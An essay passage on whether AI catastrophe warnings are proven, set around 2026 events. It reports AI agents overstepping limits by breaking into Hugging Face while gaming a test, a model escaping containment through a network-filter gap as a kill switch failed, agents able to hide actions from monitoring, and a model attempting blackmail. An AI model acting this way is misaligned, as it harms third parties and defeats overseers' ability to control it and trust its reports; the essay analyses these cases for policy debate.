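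The stated reason was that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The letter doesn't mention the break-in, and this reason predates it. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited research on self-improving AI that it had published in June, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

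The signers had different reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted to show that others in the industry also saw a possible need to coordinate. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI would be very difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore partly a statement by the companies, which makes it weaker evidence of a staff revolt but stronger evidence that company leaders had become willing to discuss a slowdown.

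Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him the industry must slow down. One was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared what a more capable swarm might do if it was as badly aligned.

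He also wrote that the 2023 call for a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Studying the models of 2023 to learn how to control dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Newer models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them during a delay.

Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so he already believed AI was dangerous. Before the break-in, he had also complained that politics moves too slowly for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By September, he also wanted the companies to slow down. If we accept his account, faster progress and the break-in changed his mind about that, rather than the earlier arguments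 for a pause.

We may not want to entirely accept Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that companies are racing dangerously but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares. A company in front loses less if everyone slows down together. Still, one part of Amodei's plan burdens Anthropic alone. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever other companies did. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would limit how fast AI could improve itself, though he still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor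 desirable.

The parts of the plan that depend on governments have made less progress. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China did agree to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could be useful in an emergency but doesn't slow AI development.

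On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so companies can choose their own examiners.

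The accord's wording suggests that a recent incident prompted it. The companies promised to make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which OpenAI's agents had just done. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage in full. But the companies also promised to monitor the "alignment" of their models, a word that came into politics from people who had been warning about AI for years. The accord probably changed little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to let in outside evaluators, but it may have changed more at companies that had made no such promise.

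### Incidents or arguments?

The rival explanation is that the break-in achieved all this after years of argument had failed. In a conversation with Shapira, the journalist Robert Wright said that people like Shapira were having some effect, but that "most of the credit" should go to "the OpenAI agent swarm". Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called the incident a potential catalyst for legislation and complained that companies could still choose whether to report such failures. He was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and had asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

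The simplest form of this explanation can't be right, because Sunak's institute and California's law came before the break-in at Hugging Face. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, Trump also ordered a voluntary system for checking advanced models before release, though Crowell & Moring thinks he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities. But public arguments about extinction had been prominent since 2023, and it was only after July 2026 that the heads of the largest laboratories agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

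Coxon resigned more than seven weeks after the break-in became public, yet Singal thinks Coxon's post was the turning point in public discussion. Coxon's warning reached far more people than news of the break-in had. But it might have attracted much less attention without the break-in, as Leike's similar complaint did in 2024.

Governments could agree on an ozone treaty quickly after scientists found the hole because chemists had already spent eleven years working out what CFCs might do. Similarly, METR existed before the break-in because some people were already worried about losing control of AI. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI working for people. Without such warnings, OpenAI would still have treated the attack as a security failure, and Congress might have held hearings about it, but probably nobody would have been ready to investigate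 what the agents were trying to do. So the incident may have been necessary for the response, while earlier warnings influenced its form.

### The pauses and the withheld model

OpenAI has taken the most direct action of anyone by pausing training twice. In August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its newest models for two weeks. On 20 September a research model got past another set of restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the system that filtered its internet connections and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

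OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

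Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within limits the company had set.

OpenAI linked the September pause to a particular escape, so ordinary warnings about extinction probably had less to do with it. A company that had never heard of AI takeover would also fix a system that let its software attack strangers, if only to avoid lawsuits. But it might not have stopped training its best models, since most software companies keep writing code when they find a security hole. The pause lasted eleven days at one company, whereas the 2023 letter asked every laboratory to stop for at least six months.

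### Which warnings have the events supported?

The break-in supports the warning that AI can do harm without malice. Singal calls it a small-scale example of what people who talk about paperclip maximizers have in mind. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They got internet access and broke into other computers as steps toward completing a task. The case for danger usually begins with this argument about subgoals, which now has a real example.

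The events also count against the belief, which many of Field's experts accepted, that we can always just turn AI off. To turn a system off, people have to notice the problem in time and the switch has to work. In July, OpenAI stopped its agents only after another company told it what they were doing. In September, the kill switch reportedly failed, though OpenAI still contained the model.

Skeptics can fairly point out that better security might have prevented the July incident, and that Hugging Face survived. But these points are not very reassuring if companies racing each other tend to be careless.

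The most serious warnings remain untested. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody has shown that they had lasting goals of their own or wanted power for any other purpose. Some accepted the end of their own run to help the others, which we would not expect if each had a strong drive to survive, although a group could have such a drive even if its members did not. The defenders also didn't know about them at first. We have not seen what would happen if a more capable swarm fought people determined to stop it, or if AI improved itself faster than anyone could check.

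Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet is more specific than most because it has a deadline of September 2027. If no such attack has happened by then, he could still have been right, because companies may have prevented it by taking more care. But evaluators could test whether agents had acquired the necessary abilities by letting them attack an isolated copy of a large network. Engineers did something similar before 2000, when they set computer clocks forward to check for date errors.

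## Who has to prove what?

Until evaluators run tests like that, people have to decide what to make of Amodei's forecast without knowing whether it is right. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe is therefore about who has to produce evidence. The side with the burden of proof loses if neither side produces any. The other side has a presumption in its favor, so its position stands until someone gives a good enough reason to abandon it.

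Richard Whately, an English logician, brought these legal ideas into the study of argument in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He thought the presumption usually favors existing institutions, so anyone who proposes a change has to give reasons for it. But he didn't treat a presumption as evidence. When a court presumes that a prisoner is innocent, he wrote, it only requires the accusers to prove their case. It isn't judging that the prisoner is probably innocent, or it would have to release him at once.

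Both sides of the AI debate can claim Whately's presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. Companies are mostly free to build advanced AI, so anyone who wants to forbid it is asking for a change in the law. But the companies propose to build machines more capable than people, which would change the world far more than a new law would.

The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that the burden of proof depends on what people are trying to do and how bad a mistake would be. Someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should presume that it is. They may have no evidence of a bullet and may even think the gun is probably empty, but checking is easy and a mistake could kill somebody.

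### Believing a warning and acting on it

Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the chance of being wrong when we accept or reject a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence we need depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

If an action would completely prevent the harm, we can work out how likely the harm has to be before the action is worth taking:

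threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

Suppose we agree with the jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Convicting an innocent person is then ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, so a jury should be at least 10/11, or 91 percent, sure before it convicts. If staying in a burning building is 999 times as bad as leaving one that is not on fire, people should leave when the chance of a fire is above 0.1 percent, even if they believe there is almost certainly no fire.

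"Prove it" can be a demand for evidence to believe a claim or for evidence to act on it. Someone may reasonably want strong evidence before believing that AI will kill everyone, but much weaker evidence before paying for research on the danger. Skeptics sometimes conclude that nothing needs to be done because they don't believe the claim, and people who warn about AI sometimes treat the case for precautions as evidence that catastrophe is likely.

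*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* attributes some of the field's inaction to a confusion between cautious predictions and cautious decisions. In a 2001 example it quotes from Yudkowsky, a cautious forecaster estimating a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Researchers who predict modest effects from AI may feel careful while building something that is safe only if their predictions are right.

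A commenter objected that some of the feared scenarios are more like asking whether the bridge will make cars go a million times faster. This is a fair limit on the bridge analogy, because engineers prepare for heavy trucks but not for everything anyone can imagine. They still need some estimate of what is likely.

### Must the more elaborate story be proved?

Hanania puts the burden of proof on "the side that has an elaborate story to tell". He points out that we dismiss most science fiction as a forecast even when we can't say exactly where it goes wrong. He makes a similar point about claims that aliens have visited Earth. The aliens would have to exist, want to come, have the resources for the trip, and be advanced enough to get here but careless enough to be caught in blurry photographs.

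He relies on the rule of probability that a story becomes less likely with each detail we add. He also argues that critics need only one good objection. If ten objections each have a 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. But this assumes that the objections are independent. If they all depend on the same belief, such as that intelligence gives a machine little power, they may all be right or all wrong together, and the chance could be as low as 20 percent.

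Pinker similarly complains that people who worry about AI pile one dubious assumption on another. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes his remark that the deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". He is right that long chains are weaker than they feel. But if an argument has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being right given the ones before, the conclusion still has an 11 percent chance, about what Hubinger and Hinton suggested. Pinker would have to show that some of the steps are much less likely than 80 percent.

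It is also unclear which side has the more elaborate story. A story in which an AI designs a virus, hides it and releases it on a certain day is very detailed and therefore unlikely. "People lose control of a superintelligence somehow" is much less detailed, and many different stories would make it true. People who expect everything to go well may need a complicated story too, in which alignment works, companies stay careful and no government misuses the technology. Hanania's rule is good for judging particular scenarios, but it doesn't settle who has the burden of proof for the general claim.

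### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn about AI for a mathematical model. On the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023, he said he had asked many well-informed people whether there was a model "of how the world is supposed to end". *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his conclusion that after 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". He pointed out that people worried about COVID or climate change have models that others can examine and test against data.

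This was an exaggeration. In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had published an estimate with six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
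| Some of the dangerous ones seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This leaves humanity permanently without power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. These numbers are guesses, and Cowen could reply that he wanted something people can test against data. But anyone who disagrees with the result can at least say which guess is wrong.

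One person who took up Cowen's challenge built a simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at supervising it. The builder sent it to Cowen and reported that they both considered it "cool, but not actual evidence". They were right, because the collapse follows from the builder's assumptions. Another commenter thought that any equations at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge".

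Economists have since written more models. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* is aimed at skeptics with a background in economics. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* are extremely sensitive to how averse people are to risk, which no experiment on AI can measure. This is useful to know but unlikely to convince anyone that the danger is real.

Cowen's demand also fits poorly with his own view of the future. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he wrote that no one can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as no one could have foreseen those of the printing press. If so, nobody could give him a reliable model of how the world ends, even if it were going to. It would be more reasonable to ask for models of parts of the problem that researchers can measure, such as whether AI systems'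 ability to evade monitors is improving faster than monitors' ability to catch them.

### Cowen's demand for a bet

Cowen also thinks people who expect a catastrophe should bet on it in financial markets. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. Hardly anyone who worries about AI seems to do this. He suspects "deep down" they realize it won't be that bad.

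The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen was answering, had said that he expects AI to help the economy enormously but sees some chance that it will kill everyone. A bet against shares would lose money if AI helped the economy, and nobody would be left to collect if it killed everyone. Cowen replies that Chivers could own shares and buy puts as well. He adds that in many bad scenarios share prices would crash during a frightening period long before everyone died, and the puts would pay.

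His second reply is a good answer to anybody who expects smaller disasters first. If a swarm of agents took over the internet, as Amodei says might soon happen, shares would probably fall sharply and most people would survive. But whether the puts are worth buying depends on their price. Suppose they cost $5,000 a year and would pay $200,000 in a crash. They would break even on average if the chance of a crash that people survive were 2.5 percent a year. Someone who puts extinction at 10 percent within a decade, but a survivable crash at only 1 percent a year, would lose money on average. Puts also expire, so somebody who expects trouble at an unknown date in the next twenty years might have to keep buying them for all twenty. Brokers might also be unable to pay while a swarm controlled the internet.

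People who worry about AI often advise investors to bet on it rather than against it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalls that they told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which did very well, and that some recommended bets on a rapid rise in the stock market. They expect AI to become enormously powerful before it becomes dangerous, so Yglesias argues that the opposite view, for an investor, is that AI is a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI.

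Some people have made direct bets. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Paying Yudkowsky upfront avoids the problem that nobody can collect after an extinction, but it makes the bet a loan at a little over 5 percent a year above inflation. Anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate has no reason to take the bet, however frightened they are.

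Interest rates are a better place than share prices to look for investors' opinions. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect either to be much richer or to be dead. Lenders then have to offer savers more, and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) rise. In the simplest model,

r = ρ + δ + γg

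where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If investors came to expect a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years, δ would rise by about 1 percentage point, and so would r. The effect on share prices is ambiguous, because hopes of growth and fears of extinction can push them in opposite directions. That weakens Cowen's argument that worried people should obviously bet against shares.

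Investors didn't seem worried when researchers looked. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on long-term American bonds tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. But Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) warns that "economic growth" can mean different things. Someone who expects AI to invent a cure for aging, for example, might save more to afford it. The releases also came before the Hugging Face break-in, and investors could be wrong.

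This is some evidence against a high and widely recognized risk, but it doesn't show whether people who warn about AI are sincere. Many people who believe in earthquakes don't buy earthquake insurance. Coxon gave up his unvested shares, which is better evidence of what he believes than whether he owns a put option.

### Are the warnings unfalsifiable?

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unfalsifiable. All three founded Mechanize, a company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world. They complain that the book's chapter on why AI will be misaligned includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real systems.

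Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker AI systems, so that people can check it in time. They don't ask for proof from a superintelligence, which nobody has. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents that they say show AI systems have alien drives, such as a model that tried blackmail and a chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human, so the incidents fit a theory of human drives better.

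That reply is a good objection to the word "alien", but it isn't very comforting. Human drives can be dangerous too, as Hitler's were, and a commenter pointed out that a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, because he would have preferences that other people don't share.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that friendly behavior should count as evidence. If a coworker brings in cookies, nobody should suspect her of trying to poison the office without a specific reason, even though it is logically possible. This is sensible about coworkers because we have long experience with them and know that they rarely poison anyone. We have no such record for AI systems powerful enough to get away with harming us. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that companies train chatbots to sound friendly. If a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its goals were, its friendliness is as uninformative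 as the shareholding executive's assurance that his system is safe.

Barnett and colleagues' best objection is to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution. Evolution favored people who had many children, but people invented contraception, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to depart from what they were trained for too. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. Training changes every connection in an AI's network directly, more like how a child learns from the people around it. If you raise someone in a culture that condemns lending at interest, they will probably condemn it too. Barnett and colleagues conclude that "you do get what you train for".

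The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against this. The agents were trying to do well on a test, which is plausibly something their training had rewarded, but OpenAI didn't want them to attack another company. So developers may get the behavior they reward and still not get what they want. Barnett and colleagues had listed this kind of cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*, among the most plausible future risks, so the incident fits their view as well.

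They also expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by fixing what goes wrong in each version. Yudkowsky and Soares think this fails once an AI can defeat us, because the methods then have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, such as being hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, as Microsoft is. The events of 2026 fit both views, because OpenAI repaired flaws after its agents escaped but had not itself noticed the July attack.

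The charge of unfalsifiability is partly right. Nobody can safely test the claim that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", but researchers can test several of its premises, such as whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them. Yudkowsky and Soares should say which results would make them less worried. Barnett and colleagues should say which results would make them doubt that trial and error will be enough, because almost any incident short of extinction is compatible with "we'll fix problems as they come up".

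### Is p(doom) too unreliable for policy?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, forecasters have neither records like those insurers use nor a well-tested theory like the one astronomers use for asteroids. That leaves personal judgment, and they doubted that it deserves the authority that a number gives it. They also thought governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a forecast that reasonable people can reject.

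Estimates of the risk vary. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. "Superforecasters", who have a good record on other questions, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed their estimates. We can't simply adopt the superforecasters' figure either, because a good record on elections and wars doesn't show that somebody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event.

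But a legislature has to make a choice, even if it chooses to do nothing. Differences among reasonable estimates matter when they would change that choice. A law that is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.1 percent is justified on either group's estimate, so legislators don't need to know which group is right. They do need to know if the law is worth its cost only when the risk is above 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against expensive policies that depend on one person's high estimate, and weakest against cheap policies.

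*Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that forecasts more than a decade ahead become unknowable if they need several assumptions to hold, and it recommends concentrating on near-term harms instead. This argument was stronger when most warnings were about the distant future. Amodei's forecast covers less than a year, and Hubinger's covers ten years.

People may also worry more about a risk because they understand it poorly. The researcher Ben Garfinkel noticed that the dangers people in his field worry about most also tend to be the hardest to analyze. Someone who hears of a new danger might reasonably give it a 10 percent chance. If research could settle the matter, it would have a 90 percent chance of dispelling the worry and a 10 percent chance of confirming it, so the estimate should stay at 10 percent until somebody does the research.

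### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen's post on the printing press, Scott Alexander argues that some critics wrongly reason that we have no idea what will happen and therefore "it'll be fine". He gives the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, where we would be completely uncertain about what would happen but nobody would relax.

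Alexander finds three better versions of Cowen's argument. One is that inventions have never killed everyone, so a new one probably won't. He answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which would suggest that we are doomed. Each side can pick the comparison that suits it, as with lists of past false alarms. Another version is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so its chance must be small. But if aliens were approaching Earth, we could list a hundred things they might want, including to give us gingerbread cookies, and this wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1 percent.

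His third version is that we should treat a claim as false until someone proves it. He recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, when in fact nobody had studied the question. A lack of evidence counts against a danger only if we would expect to have seen some by now. If p is the chance that the danger is real and s is the chance that a real danger would already have shown itself, then after seeing no sign of it the chance is

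p × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p × s)

Suppose p is 30 percent. If a real danger would very likely have shown itself already (s is 80 percent), the lack of any sign lowers the estimate to 8 percent. If it probably wouldn't have shown itself yet (s is 10 percent), the estimate falls only to 28 percent. People who think that dangerous behavior appears only in very capable systems have a low s, and they should accept that this makes their view harder to test.

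Alexander goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50 percent chance. We might be totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone with a virus, with drones or by some other method, but these can't each have a 50 percent chance. The probability we assign depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the same objection he makes to counting futures.

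He also leaves out what may be Cowen's main argument. Cowen inferred partly from ignorance that people should "take the plunge", but he also thought that the world was about to become unstable anyway, that no international agreement was possible, and that if America waited, China would build the technology instead. He supported work on alignment too, and had funded some of it. His reasons for going ahead could be good ones even if the risk is large, but they are claims about the world that need evidence. The American and Chinese agreement on an AI hotline is at least a small sign that cooperation is possible.

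By 2026 Cowen was less agnostic about how fast AI would improve. The Cato Institute's *AI must we act now* lists him among the signers of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. Accepting this doesn't commit him to thinking AI will kill anyone, but it makes it harder for him to call every specific future a distant possibility.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called saying "not convinced" a game of "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes there is no risk until someone proves it, and the other assumes there is a risk until someone proves safety. Another commenter joked that nobody had disproved that an alien fleet was coming to demolish Earth for a highway, so perhaps we need advanced AI at once to save us. The joke is fair, because both sides have to justify their probability estimates, and people who warn about AI can't do that just by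 pointing out that nobody has ruled out a catastrophe.

### Waiting for better evidence

Evidence often arrives after the best time to act. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired for a large group of governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may be unprepared for a sudden danger. The report's 2025 edition mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on precautions that take effect when certain warning signs appear, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

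The first is attractive because people who disagree about the risk can agree on it. A skeptic who thinks AI will never escape its restrictions should expect the precautions never to start. But it works only if somebody looks for the signs and the signs appear early enough. The *Four mindset disagreements* post, drawing on an essay by Yudkowsky, warns that there may be no fire alarm for AI, only signs that people can always explain away.

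Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025) that the evidence can be biased. Companies control much of the information about their systems and can choose what to publish. Researchers also find it easier to measure familiar harms than new ones, and many depend on the industry for money or jobs. Requiring governments to wait for proof would therefore reward companies for not looking for harms. The tobacco industry made a similar demand for proof, asking for more research for decades while people died of lung cancer.

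Their remedy is to start with policies that produce evidence, and they list 15 aims for regulators, such as making developers report incidents and let outsiders examine their systems. This fits the low burden of proof for cheap precautions, since the rules would be useful even if the evidence showed that AI is safe. But a small company would have to pay someone to write the reports, and the rules don't specify what legislators should do with them.

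Tobacco is an imperfect comparison too. By the time the industry was asking for more research, scientists had already found far more cancer among smokers than among nonsmokers. Someone who asks for better evidence about superintelligence may be stalling, but they may also be right that little evidence exists.

### What four different claims need

*AI catastrophe deserves study.* Anyone who claims this has to show that there is a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen, that the chance of it isn't negligible, and that studying it might teach us something that would change what people do. Hanania and Cowen both accept the claim, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face are more than enough evidence for it. Anyone proposing a particular research program still has to show that it would teach us something.

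The claim that development should be halted needs much more support. Its supporters have to show that the risk is large enough to justify the lost benefits, that a halt would reduce it, and that other companies or countries wouldn't carry on. They also have to say what people would do with the time and what would end the halt. Someone can reject a halt on any of these grounds and still think the danger is great, as Amodei does when he calls a complete pause unfeasible. Supporters have more to prove if the halt is longer or wider. A two-week halt at one company after an escape needs far less support than a worldwide ban with no end date.

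The claim that the risk from AI is negligible is a strong claim about the future, though people often treat it as the default if the warnings fail. When some people feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. A person who thinks the risk from AI is negligible needs an argument of this kind, such as good evidence that AI will stop improving well before it could threaten us, or that our defenses would hold against much more capable systems.

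To show that a particular argument for the risk fails, a critic needs to find only one false premise or one bad inference. If Barnett and colleagues are right that training an AI is very different from evolution, then Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison fails, and critics can say so without giving their own p(doom). The danger could still be real for other reasons.

For centuries, Scottish juries could return a verdict of "not proven", which freed the accused without declaring them innocent. "Not proven" is also a good answer to an argument about AI, but it establishes only that the argument has failed. The failure may leave a proposed ban without enough support, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible or that building the technology is safe.

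Developers who say a system is safe are also making a claim, and they have to support it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing it because the company's evidence of safety was too weak. She didn't have to prove the drug was harmful, and she was still asking for better data when doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that it caused severe birth defects.

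Developers also hold most of the evidence. Outsiders can't show that an unreleased model is dangerous if they can't examine it, so it would be unfair to make them prove it. Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof when only one side has access to the facts.

Testing alone can't easily meet this burden. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better because it detects a test. Outside reviewers may also find problems, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI's monitoring.

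The burden of proof on developers can also be too heavy. Nobody can prove that a system will never do harm, so a regulator who demanded this would block every useful product, including ones that save lives. A company releasing a better spelling checker should have to provide very little evidence of safety, while one that wants to let AI agents design their successors should have to provide much more and present it to people the company didn't choose.

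## Must a critic offer an alternative?

When a critic answers a warning about AI with "not proven" and explains what is wrong with the argument, people often expect them to say what they believe instead, or what they would do.

People who say critics must offer an alternative want different things. Some want critics to answer the argument rather than comment on whoever made it. Others want a rival explanation of the evidence, a probability, or a policy. A critic can supply any one of these without the others.

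### Four demands on critics

Nearly everyone agrees that critics should answer the argument, since a critic who talks only about the other side's motives commits the genetic fallacy. There is less agreement about which argument to answer. Barnett and colleagues complained that people who fear AI have "no standard argument to respond to", and they concentrated on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A reader objected that critics can read several texts and reply to the best version of the case, as scholars usually do. That is fair to ask of critics who conclude that there is no good case for the danger, but those who conclude only that one book is unconvincing need to have read only that book. The book's defenders shouldn't move to another argument without admitting that the first one failed.

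Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, offers a rival explanation for an OpenAI agent's breach of a website belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. He takes the breach as a sign that the real danger from AI is mundane, and he thinks the laboratories make it worse by fixating on "a coming machine god". A warner could see the same breach as an early loss of control. If such breaches are ordinary security failures, then ordinary security, such as narrower permissions and better monitoring, should keep working as agents improve. If the warners are right, even careful companies should find each generation of agents harder to contain.

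The demand for a probability came up in an argument on LessWrong. A skeptic there put the chance of doom between 2 and 20 percent and said the arguments for it were bad. A commenter agreed, but added that the arguments for survival were "equally incomplete and bad". He compared the dispute to people arguing, before anyone had invented the engine, about whether a person could survive driving a boat at ninety miles an hour. Some people survive it and some don't, depending on the engineering and the driver. Another reader then demanded a good argument for survival from the skeptic. The skeptic said that a hundred reasons to be nervous could be matched with a hundred reasons to be optimistic. The reader replied that the estimate should then be 50 percent.

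The reader was right to ask for an argument, because the skeptic had given a fairly low estimate, and a low estimate needs reasons as much as a high one does. But two bad lists of reasons don't add up to a coin toss. (An estimate that goes as high as 20 percent isn't very reassuring either.)

Some critics won't estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ball wrote in Prospect that the real counterargument to Coxon and Hubinger is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He doesn't need an estimate to object to how journalists treat insiders. But he also calls talk of an AI apocalypse a distraction from AI's real problems, and for that claim he needs at least a rough idea of how likely the apocalypse is.

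The demand for a policy often comes from people who dislike every policy they have seen. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi discusses the expectation, common inside AI companies, that people will eventually hand control to AI systems and hope for the best. He thinks the alternatives he has heard are worse or would fail, except for not building superintelligence. He says it would be "really good" for someone to find a better plan. Boaz Barak proposes using AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. thezvi replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. The demand worked well here because Barak made a proposal and thezvi could point to what was missing.

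### Geuss on constructive criticism

In *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, the philosopher Raymond Geuss (2012) imagines that an unqualified surgeon has killed his aunt in a routine operation. Geuss can criticize the surgeon without knowing what would have kept her alive, and certainly without being able to perform the operation himself.

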